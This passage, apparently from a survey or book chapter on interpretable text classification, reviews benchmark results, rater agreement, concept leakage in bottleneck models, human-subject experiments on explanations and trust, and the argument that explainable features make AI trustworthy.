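| Topics from LDA | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.576 |
| Topics from BERTopic, a newer neural method | 0.658 | 0.789 | 0.556 |
| Single words | 0.658 | 0.736 | 0.606 |
| Concepts from Text Bottleneck Models | 0.707 | 0.860 | 0.605 |
| LLM-assisted Feature Discovery | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.631 |
| Embedding, compressed to a few numbers | 0.763 | 0.908 | 0.649 |
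| Embedding with L1 logistic regression | 0.790 | 0.929 | 0.695 |
| Embedding with a tree-based classifier | 0.782 | 0.909 | 0.698 |

The numbers are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 0.5. (The published averages for BERTopic and the compressed embedding are about 0.01 higher than their ten separate scores imply, which doesn't change any conclusion.)

Over all ten tasks, the new method, which applies the two criteria, scored no lower than the bottleneck models and about eight points lower than the best use of embeddings, which no reader can interpret. The last two columns show that on the six tasks outside news, the bottleneck models did no better than a short list of words. Their whole lead over words came from the news tasks, where a concept nearly repeated the label. The new method kept a small lead of 2.5 points over words on the other six.

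Even that lead is uncertain. Wang and colleagues split each dataset into training and test texts only once. Refitting the final classifier with five random seeds changed the scores by less than 0.005, but they did not rerun the feature search, which would cause most of the chance variation. Nearly every score is a multiple of 0.005, as it would be with 200 test texts split evenly between the categories. If the test sets were that size, a single score near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.03.

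Single words were also at a disadvantage. To keep the comparison even, the researchers allowed only as many words as their own method had found features, between 3 and 33 depending on the task, whereas an ordinary linear classifier has thousands. Words still beat both kinds of named features on a consumer-finance task and on deceptive reviews. On the reviews, the new method scored 0.600, about the same as the bottleneck concepts and 14 points below the words.

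The new method's loss is surprising because a lexical feature can be a single word, so it could have found the same words. The difference probably comes from how each method searches. The chi-squared test counts every word across the whole training collection, so it will pick up an ordinary word that deceptive reviewers use slightly more often. A language model that compares a few reviews at a time is unlikely to detect such a small difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks where a person could write down the rules, and that it loses information on tasks such as sarcasm and deception.

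The new method costs $5 to $15 and takes three to ten hours for 1,000 texts, making it several times as expensive as a bottleneck model.

### What people agreed on

The method was meant mainly to find features that people can apply, rather than to be accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this with 194 paid raters on two of the tasks. At least three raters applied each definition to the same 25 texts. The researchers used kappa to measure agreement between each pair of raters, and then between the majority's answers and the values the classifier had used.

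| Task | Who was compared | New method | Bottleneck concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Person and person | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | Majority and model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | Person and person | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | Majority and model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

At a kappa of 0.26, a person who applied the definition of a bottleneck concept such as sarcasm would often get a different value from the classifier's. The display would show the concept's name and its exact contribution, but the person could not reliably reproduce the value behind them. Jurists and clerks who review contested decisions need at least to be able to reproduce that value.

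The new method's results are clearly better, but many of its features are patterns, and a program searching for a pattern in the same text gets the same answer every time. Two models therefore always agree on these features, which helps to explain why the average kappa between models was 0.97. Models can agree perfectly on whether "late" occurs even when the word isn't a clear sign of lateness, as in the message about the late father.

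Patterns also explain how two people could agree at only 0.69 while the majority of three agreed with the model at 0.99. People searching a text by eye sometimes overlook a word. By the noise formula, a kappa of 0.69 allows each person to be wrong on up to 8.5% of texts. If three people err independently at that rate, their majority is wrong on only about 2%.

The semantic features are a harder test of clarity, because someone has to interpret the definition. On the science news task, people had rated five of them often enough to compare. The two models' agreement on these averaged 0.75, above the threshold of 0.70, but people's averaged only 0.39. The models agreed more closely than people did on four of the five. By the noise formula, agreement of 0.75 would mean that at most 7% of the values are wrong, while 0.39 is compatible with up to 19%. So a screen that uses two language models can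 admit features that people can't apply consistently, as one would expect if the models tend to interpret definitions in the same way.

Wang and colleagues report this gap themselves and treat agreement between models as an upper limit on agreement between people for such features. In their analysis, noise in the feature values at the 0.70 threshold loosens the guarantee on the classifier's generalisation by a factor of 1.20, or by 1.30 to 1.45 after allowing for shared mistakes. They still consider the threshold reasonable.

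People's agreement on the bottleneck concepts for the same task was 0.45, slightly higher than on the five semantic features. Five features and nine concepts are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that the new method is clearer largely because it replaces judgements with patterns, and that its written instructions may be no clearer than those of other methods.

The figures for single features are also unreliable, because each rests on only 25 texts. If two raters each find one example of a rare feature, kappa is 1 if they pick the same text and −0.04 if they pick different ones.

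When two models applied the bottleneck concepts, no concept on any of the ten tasks reached a kappa of 0.70. Even "mention of athlete or sports team" fell short, although it matched the news section almost perfectly when one model applied it. This agreement seems too low, since a second competent reader should have found the same teams. Some of the disagreement may come from how the second model received the definitions, and not only from the concepts themselves.

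### Values that carry more than their names

A feature can have misleading values even when its definition is clear and differs from the label. In concept leakage, a concept's value carries information that its definition doesn't cover, and the classifier uses that information. Researchers found this problem in concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first predict named concepts, usually from an image, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. Text Bottleneck Models apply the same design to text.

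Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used 36,369 X-rays to show that a feature can contain information other than the concept it is named after. The network had to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from ten concepts that doctors use. The researchers trained versions that had only one concept each, and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the average error was 0.80 with the true value but 0.44 with the network's value. The true value contains all the information about the concept, so the network must have stored something else under its name.

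The cause was joint training, which adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the concepts and the grade at the same time. Moving a concept's value slightly away from the truth adds little to the combined error if it improves the grade. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two parts independently, the error for the tenth concept was 0.79, about the same as with the true value.

Separate training did not fully solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to predict from those two values whether a digit was odd or even. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the correct value of both concepts was always no. Nobody could have used that to do better than 50%, but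 the second network was right 69% of the time.

It could do this because the first network gave probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A digit that looks a little like a 4 might get 0.05, and one that looks nothing like a 4 might get 0.001. Both values mean "not a 4", but the difference between them contains information about the digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless concepts that they had generated at random.

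Question features can leak in the same way if their values are probabilities. A language model might give "Does the writer say something is late?" a probability of 0.10 for an angry message about a broken vase and 0.01 for a thank-you note. A classifier could learn to use this difference, and would then show lateness as evidence in a message that has nothing to do with lateness. In the hospital experiments by McInerney and colleagues, replacing probabilities with yes-or-no answers made the predictions worse. The probabilities may have helped partly by giving legitimate information about doubtful cases and partly through leakage.

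### Leakage through plain yes-or-no answers

Papers disagree about whether using yes-or-no concept values prevents leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), by Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, holds that a model with these values and separately trained parts has no leakage by definition. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that these values reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier found that random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect.

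The more pessimistic view seems right for answers from a language model. The model never trained on the company's labels, but it can already recognize complaints. Suppose it answers the lateness question for 100 messages and wrongly answers yes for ten complaints that are angry but not about lateness.

| | Complaints (50) | Other messages (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that do report lateness | 20 | 5 |
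| Messages for which the model answers yes | 30 | 5 |

A classifier given only the true values could label at most 65 of the 100 messages correctly, by treating every report of lateness as a complaint. A classifier given the model's answers instead labels 75 correctly. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy with the predicted values minus the best possible accuracy with the true ones, which here is ten percentage points.

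Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the mutual information that the predicted and true values each have with the label. In this example, the true values carry 0.09 bits about the label and the model's answers carry 0.21, so this measure would also detect the leak, even though every value is a yes or no. They also distinguish leakage between concepts, where the value for lateness would reveal more about another feature, such as damage, than the two have in common.

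An agreement test would miss the leak. The model's answers match the true ones for 90 of the 100 messages, which gives a kappa of 0.76, above the threshold of 0.70. A second language model that made the same ten mistakes would agree with the first perfectly. All ten mistakes are in complaints, which reveals the leak. A designer who has people check a sample of answers should therefore count the mistakes separately for each category, which takes no extra work.

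*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a more general test. It ranks the concepts by how weakly their true values relate to the label, trains one classifier on the true values of the weakest concepts and another on their predicted values, and compares the F1 scores. If the classifier trained on predicted values scores much higher, those values must contain extra information. Like the other measures, this test needs true values, which people have to supply for a question feature. Researchers can avoid that expense by using artificial texts, although customers' messages are messier. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tested its search method in a controlled experiment, where it recovered the features significantly better than a direct request to a language model did.

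A low leakage score doesn't prove that a classifier's predictions depend on its named concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four kinds of concept model, and one had nearly zero leakage of both kinds. This was because it predicted the label directly from the image, so its concepts didn't have to carry extra information about the label.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), by Espinosa Zarlenga, argues that some leakage is often necessary, although most researchers treat it as a defect. Lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a list omits scales, a model that must recognise reptiles from the remaining concepts will do badly unless it can get the missing information some other way. He adds that critics who claim that leakage destroys interpretability rarely define the term.

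His own test is whether the prediction improves when an expert replaces a wrong concept value with the right one. He reports that a model can pass this test despite leakage if its training includes cases where all the concepts have been corrected. The test is a reasonable requirement for a model that doctors use as an assistant.

The lateness feature fails this test. If a clerk corrects the feature's ten wrong answers, the classifier's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, because the corrections remove the only sign that those customers were angry. A customer who contests the decision can also show that she never mentioned a delay, and the company would have to admit that its stated reason was false even though it had classified her message correctly.

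The designer of a text classifier can make better use of the missing information by keeping the lateness answers as accurate as possible and adding a separate feature that isn't presented as interpretable. This could be a score from an embedding, which the display would list as "other evidence: +0.8". Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding spare capacity did not prevent leakage, but they had to train everything jointly, so the named concepts could still shift. With question features, the language model's answers are fixed before the weights are fitted, so the extra feature can't alter them.

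Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest treating leakage as a clue. If the leaky values predict the label much better than the true ones, the list of concepts is probably missing something. The designer would find out what by reading the ten angry messages. Two clerks may find it no easier to agree on "Does the writer sound angry?" than on frustration, but they would have a better chance of agreeing on "Does the writer use insults or write whole words in capitals?"

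## Experiments with people who see a model's features

Two clerks may agree perfectly on whether a customer used insults and still gain nothing from seeing that feature and its weight beside a message. Showing a clerk how much each feature contributed could help her predict how the classifier will label the next message, find faults such as how it treats "late" in a message about a dead father, or sort messages more accurately than she would alone. It could also simply make her trust the classifier more, which is useful only if the classifier is good. Researchers have tested all four outcomes, and displays that improved one often left the others unchanged.

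### Predicting the model's output

The largest experiments used linear models with readable features, though the models predicted apartment prices and didn't classify text. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 online workers for the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Only the model's presentation differed, in whether it used two of the facts or all eight and whether its weights were visible. In the two-feature version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price and each square foot added $1,000.

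In the first experiment, about 1,000 workers studied ten apartments and then estimated what the model would predict for new ones. Those who saw two weights came closest. The published test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than the other groups', a large effect. Those who saw eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw none. The results followed the same pattern in a second experiment, with 750 new workers and prices a tenth as high.

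A bag-of-words model has far more than eight weights, so it seems even harder for people to understand. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented by people who had never stayed at the hotel. One classifier was a logistic regression over the tf-idf values of single words, with 87.8% accuracy, and the other was BERT, with 89.8%.

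The 173 participants, about 25 in each group, worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They guessed the classifier's label for each review and then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident in that label. They could reword the review, for example by changing "my husband and I" to "we", but could not change the experience it described. After every edit, they saw the classifier's new confidence. During training, some groups also saw highlights showing how much each word counted. The test reviews had no highlights, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

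| Classifier | What participants saw in training | Correct guesses, all reviews | Labels changed, test reviews | Average fall in confidence, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | No highlights | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT | No highlights | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
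| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT | Weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT | Those weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

Integrated gradients, like LIME, is a post hoc method that scores each word's influence. To make the linear imitation of BERT, the researchers trained a simple word classifier on the labels BERT gave to 13,700 more reviews. The list contained the 20 words with the largest weights for each category.

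No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, not even the exact weights of the logistic regression. Those weights helped with editing while they were on the screen. Participants who saw them changed 36.7% of the labels in training, compared with 8.2% without highlights. Little of this improvement carried over to the test reviews. The paper's text describes the three-point gain in confidence reduction as statistically significant at the 5% level, but its table of effects gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0 and marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

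The clearest gain came from the list of words. With the list and the imitation's weights, participants changed 18.7 percentage points more of BERT's labels than the control group did (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). A short list is probably easier to remember than highlights scattered over 20 reviews. Arora and colleagues did not give anyone such a list for the logistic regression, so the table doesn't show that BERT is easier to understand. The designer of a linear classifier could print the list directly from its weights, whereas the list for BERT came from an imitation that labeled about one review in eight differently from BERT.

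Some studies leave the explanation on the screen while people predict the model's output. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants predicted the output for beer reviews and news articles while seeing each concept's contribution. This makes the test much easier, because a clerk who sees contributions adding up to +0.5 can predict "complaint" without having learned anything about how the classifier treats other messages.

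### Finding faults in a classifier and in single cases

People do better when they can recognise a bad feature from general knowledge. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. Its inputs were single words but its decision step was opaque, so the researchers explained its predictions with LIME, a method introduced in the same paper. The explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism category. The held-out posts had the same kind of headers, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

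The researchers tested the classifier on 819 web pages from each category, and its accuracy was 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the suspect words, scored 69.0% on the web pages. Its accuracy on the held-out newsgroup posts was 88.6%, lower than the first classifier's, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

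Online workers with no expertise in machine learning then compared explanations from the two classifiers to pick the better one. They saw up to six posts, each explained with up to six words. A separate group of 100 workers tested each combination of methods for producing the explanations and selecting the posts. Workers were good at picking the better classifier with every combination. No group chose without explanations, so the natural comparison is with guessing, which would be right half the time.

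Ribeiro and colleagues also asked workers to repair the worse classifier:

1. Ten workers each examined ten explained posts and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker.
2. Five new workers examined each of the ten resulting classifiers and marked more words, which produced 50 classifiers.
3. Five more workers examined each of those, which produced 250.

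Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, although the workers had never seen those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. With the better method of selecting posts, a sequence of three rounds removed about 200 words, and at least half the workers chose 174 of them.

This is good evidence that lay people can improve a text classifier by inspecting its features, but the task suited them because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Some useful words look just as irrelevant. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) explain in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A worker looking for irrelevant words might well delete "Chicago" and make the classifier worse, and would probably also delete a suppressor such as "the".

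Noticing that a model is wrong about a particular case is also different from finding a general fault in it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would notice such an error, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, even though the weights should have made the reason for the error obvious. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how closely people followed the model.

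In the third experiment, 1,000 workers priced all the apartments before they saw the model, and the harmful effect of visible weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment, which had 800 new workers, by showing some of them a red warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made workers who saw no warning worse at correcting the model, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, but made no significant difference for workers who saw the warning.

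A complaints display could use both remedies. The clerk could read the message and record her own answer before she sees any contributions, and the display could warn her when a message contains many words absent from the training texts. None of these experiments tested either remedy on text.

### Deciding with the model's help

People who cannot predict a model's output may still make better decisions with its help. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The reviews came from the same kind of collection that Arora and colleagues used. The classifier was a linear bag-of-words model that classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

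| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| The label and ten words shaded by the size of their weights | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighted words improved accuracy only slightly without the label but by more than ten points with it, which looks like a strong case for showing features.

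Most of that gain seems to come from deference, however. Workers who saw the label and the shaded words agreed with the classifier on 78.7% of the reviews. Suppose someone followed the classifier on a random 78.7% of reviews and contradicted it on the rest:

expected accuracy = 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

The workers scored 72.5%, barely more than this, and would have scored 87% by accepting every label. The apartment experiments had a similar result. On typical apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, but they would have done even better, on average, by copying the model's price.

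Lai and colleagues tried to teach people the patterns before the task. Some participants read guidelines taken from research papers, for example that deceptive reviews focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Others studied ten reviews with explanations. Without further help, participants then reached about 60% accuracy. With help during the task they exceeded 70%, which was not clearly better than Lai and Tan's earlier result without tutorials.

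After a tutorial, participants did about as well with coloured highlights alone as with stronger forms of help. But the colours showed which category each word favoured, so participants could often guess the classifier's label by comparing the amounts of red and green.

Explanations from a linear classifier helped people more than explanations from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%). This is some of the best evidence that readable models have practical value. The linear classifier's highlights also showed its actual weights, while BERT's came from attention or LIME, so the benefit may come from the simpler model, the exact explanations, or both.

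Detecting fake reviews is an awkward test of judgement because people who score 51% unaided have hardly any grounds for overruling a classifier, whatever it shows them. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) chose a more familiar task, deciding whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Their classifier detected six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request", then used logistic regression to predict the label from them. Each of the 363 participants judged ten emails, and by design the classifier classified eight of them correctly.

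| What participants saw with the email | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% |
| The label | 81% |
| The label and the detected concepts | 83% |
| The label and concepts that participants could change | 83% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy, but the differences between them were not significant. On the emails that the classifier got wrong, participants who saw the fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). The averages imply that both groups were right on about 87% of the other emails. The concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong labels without making them reject more of the correct ones. The experiment needs repeating because the p-value is so close to the usual limit of 0.05.

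Bogani and colleagues varied whether people saw the feature values. In the apartment experiments, where seeing more of the model made people worse at correcting it, everyone saw the feature values and only the weights were hidden from some. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. A reader who finds "time pressure" marked as present in a leisurely email has a concrete reason to doubt the label. Knowing that each bathroom adds $350,000 gives no such reason unless the reader also notices that the apartment has too many bathrooms. If this reading is right, a display should show feature values first and let the reader open the weights when she wants them.

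The researchers' second study, with 342 participants, used photographs of two sparrow species. From both studies, they conclude that concepts improve on a label alone only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively change them. Designers can't count on people to keep changing the concepts. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants made fewer changes over time and reported giving little weight to the model's predictions.

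The newer work supports the older finding that visible features add little to overall accuracy by themselves, but it offers some hope that they help people catch mistakes. Almost all the participants were lay people recruited online. The child-welfare screeners in *Sibyl* knew their cases far better, but that study did not measure whether their decisions improved. The models' age matters less for the results on linear classifiers, because word weights still work the same way. More accurate models would change how people respond to them, because someone who sees one wrong label in 50 has more reason to defer to the model, and less practice at spotting errors, than someone who sees one in eight.

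### Trusting the model

Researchers have measured trust by what people do and by what they report. Lai and Tan measured the share of the classifier's labels that workers accepted. Workers accepted 78.7% when words were highlighted according to their weights and 73.4% when words were highlighted at random. Even the random highlights led to significantly more acceptance than the label alone. The content of the real highlights therefore had some effect, but meaningless highlights also made the classifier more persuasive.

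Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Workers accepted more labels when told that the classifier was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing, than when told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed the effect. Workers accepted correct labels more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that Lai and Tan compared, but the difference was significant in only two. One of those two conditions showed random highlights, and neither showed the real ones.

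Explanations can also lower trust in a flawed model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

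Ratings are harder to interpret, because a high rating doesn't show whether the judges would reject a wrong verdict. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) report that human judges found the explanations from *SELFEXPLAIN*, a neural text classifier that explains its verdicts with phrases, more trustworthy than those of existing methods. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) similarly point out that a person may read an explanation of why a claim is misleading, find it plausible, and still share the claim.

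People's stated confidence in a model can differ from how closely they follow it, even within one experiment. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw two weights were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw none of its eight weights. But they followed its price predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

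Bogani and colleagues suggest that inaccurate concepts may reduce people's trust in a model. A clerk who notices that the classifier has wrongly marked a message as containing a threat has good reason to check the next one more carefully. A company might still see the lower trust as a drawback of showing the concepts, since some of the labels will be right.

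## The argument that explainable inputs make AI trustworthy

A company that wants people to trust its classifier may hope that readable features will be enough. Expert.ai, which sells software that extracts such features from text, makes this case in *How Explainable Feature Engineering Can Establish Trust in AI* (2021). The article recommends the company's own technology and ends with an invitation to request a demo. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and researchers with nothing to sell accept several of its steps:

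1. Trustworthy AI needs explainability.
2. Explainability means understanding how certain inputs lead to given outputs.
3. Explainable features supply that understanding.
4. Features that follow from rules are explainable.
5. Such features therefore establish trust in a model and satisfy the regulations that protect consumers from AI.

Near the end, expert.ai concedes that "no machine learning model is completely explainable", because people can no longer follow the decision once the data enter the algorithm. Taken literally, this defeats the argument, because if nobody can follow the inputs past the features, nobody can use the features to understand how inputs lead to outputs.

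But the concession is too broad. Anyone can add up the contributions in the refund message to get the classifier's score, which is impossible with a large neural network. The argument therefore depends on what kind of model makes the decision, and the article doesn't specify one when it recommends combining rule-made features with machine learning.

### Trust and trustworthiness

"Establishing trust" can mean getting people to trust a system or making the system deserve their trust. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. A judge may trust a risk score that is racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a reliable navigation system. By this definition, a classifier can be trustworthy to the engineer who built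 it but not to the clerk who uses it, when only the engineer has good reason to rely on it.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add that trust always concerns a particular commitment, such as labelling messages correctly or ignoring customers' names. They call trust warranted if the system's ability to keep the commitment causes the trust. Researchers can test this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. In Lai and Tan's experiment, random highlights made workers accept more of the classifier's labels. The extra trust was unwarranted because the highlights were unrelated to the classifier's ability.

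Expert.ai's conclusion has weak support as a claim about people's attitudes. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in trust. Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust: the person already trusts the system completely, the person can't understand the explanation, or the explanation reveals a fault. In the last case, the designer should want trust to fall. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that work linking explanations to trust tends to focus on using them to confirm correct predictions and to neglect using them to expose wrong ones.

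The claim that explainable inputs make AI trustworthy is better read as being about whether the AI deserves trust than about whether people trust it. A seller may want customers' trust even if the product doesn't deserve it, but everyone else has more reason to care whether it does.

### Whether trustworthy AI has to be explainable

Many people accept this premise. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems*, report that national and international guidelines treat explainability as central to trustworthy AI. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) likewise holds that making AI trustworthy first requires making it explainable. Kästner and colleagues support the premise by arguing that a person needs grounds for believing that a system works properly, and that an accurate explanation can provide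 them.

Evidence other than an explanation can also give people grounds to trust a classifier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from a model's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its behaviour. Extrinsic trust can draw on an expert's opinion, the model's results in use, or test sets. If clerks check a random 1,000 recent messages and find that a complaints classifier mislabelled 50, its error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points, however opaque the classifier is.

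A classifier's track record is good evidence only to the extent that the texts people have checked resemble the texts it will be used on later. The newsgroup classifier that relied on header words did well on posts with similar headers but badly on web pages. A track record can also be missing for the people most likely to object to a decision. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

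In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) defend the link between explanation and trust using an account of trust as "anti-monitoring", roughly the idea that someone who trusts a system relies on it without constantly checking it. An explanation could then help justify checking less. The company with the complaints classifier can keep checking, though, because reading a sample of messages each month takes little work.

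So explainability isn't necessary in general. It matters most when checking is expensive, when conditions change or when the outcomes of decisions stay hidden.

A simple model isn't sufficient for trust either. Jacovi and colleagues hold that intrinsic trust requires a person to understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches what they already consider good reasoning. Most people would agree that a classifier shouldn't judge a text by its number of commas, and anyone can look up the weight for commas in a linear classifier. But a patient who reads that "apical lucency" lowered the score for a collapsed lung probably has no view on whether it should, so even a simple model might give her no grounds for trust.

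### Readable inputs to an opaque decision

Zytek and colleagues argue that "models are only as interpretable as their features". This only partly supports expert.ai's argument, because it sets an upper limit on how interpretable a model can be. Unreadable features can make a model hard to interpret even when its decision step is readable, but it doesn't follow that readable features can make up for an opaque decision step, such as a neural network over words.

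Expert.ai also makes the more modest claim, correctly, that explainable features give people a baseline for evaluating discrepancies in the data. Suppose a network receives the feature DELAY with a value of 1 for the message about a customer's late father. A clerk can see that the value is wrong without knowing what the network does with it. She can then change it to 0 and rerun the network to see whether the mistake affected the classification. She couldn't spot or test a mistake this way in the 2,107th number of an embedding.

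How much a person can learn this way depends on the number of features. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs to the decision step:

| Yes-or-no features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion |

With ten yes-or-no features, a program can run the network on every possible input and print all 1,024 verdicts. The printout would be a complete record of what the decision step does, even if nobody understood the network's weights. An auditor could look for pairs of rows where changing one answer reverses the verdict and ask whether it should. With 30 features the printout would have more than a billion rows, too many to check this way, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would produce vastly more.

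This is a better defence of explainable inputs than expert.ai gives, but it only works if there are very few features and each one can be checked. If the features were a language model's answers to ten questions, it would be easy to audit how the classifier used those answers to reach a decision, but how the language model produced them would remain opaque.

### Features made by rules

Expert.ai says its features are explainable because rules determine them. It gives the example of a keyword search that, without language understanding, treats "house" the same whether it means a home or the act of holding something. Short rules are useful because they give the same value every time, readers can apply them by hand, and a designer's correction applies to every later message.

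A clear rule can still measure the wrong thing, as DELAY does when it counts "late father" as a delay. Repeatability makes such errors worse in one respect, because they affect the same people every time. A company that used DELAY would repeatedly misread messages from bereaved customers. Designers therefore need to compare the values of rule-based features with careful readers' judgements, just as they do with a language model's answers.

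A rule can also stop being explainable when it gets too long. When a feature depends on a large knowledge graph (a database of concepts and the relations between them), a reader may have to search through many connections to learn why the feature applies. The web-directory program that linked a spokesman called Townson to a consulting firm followed a definite procedure, but nobody could have guessed the reason for the link from the feature's name.

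A feature can look relevant, as "baseball" does for sports articles, and still need this checking. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) tested relevance as a sign of trustworthiness in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*. Their program, TOWER, counts a correct prediction as trustworthy if the words that an explanation method identifies as the reasons for it are close in meaning to the category. It measures closeness with five sets of word embeddings. The researchers chose its settings using about 1,600 models, some of them trained on deliberately damaged data.

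TOWER detected the damage, but it performed poorly on 328 explanations that people had labelled as trustworthy or not. Cho and colleagues suspect that their artificial damage was a poor substitute for real faults, but they still consider the idea promising. Closeness in meaning may also be the wrong test. "Chicago" has little to do with deception, yet it helps to identify invented hotel reviews, and "baseball" may be prominent in an article about how a city paid for its stadium.

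### The case for readable models

In the best-known defence of interpretable models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build models that are interpretable throughout, not just in their inputs, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. She reasons that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader can't tell when.

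One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to combine with the estimate themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they had a readable list of the model's features, they would immediately see that seriousness isn't one of them.

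COMPAS also requires more than 130 factors, which people type into a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, the chance that a survey contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73

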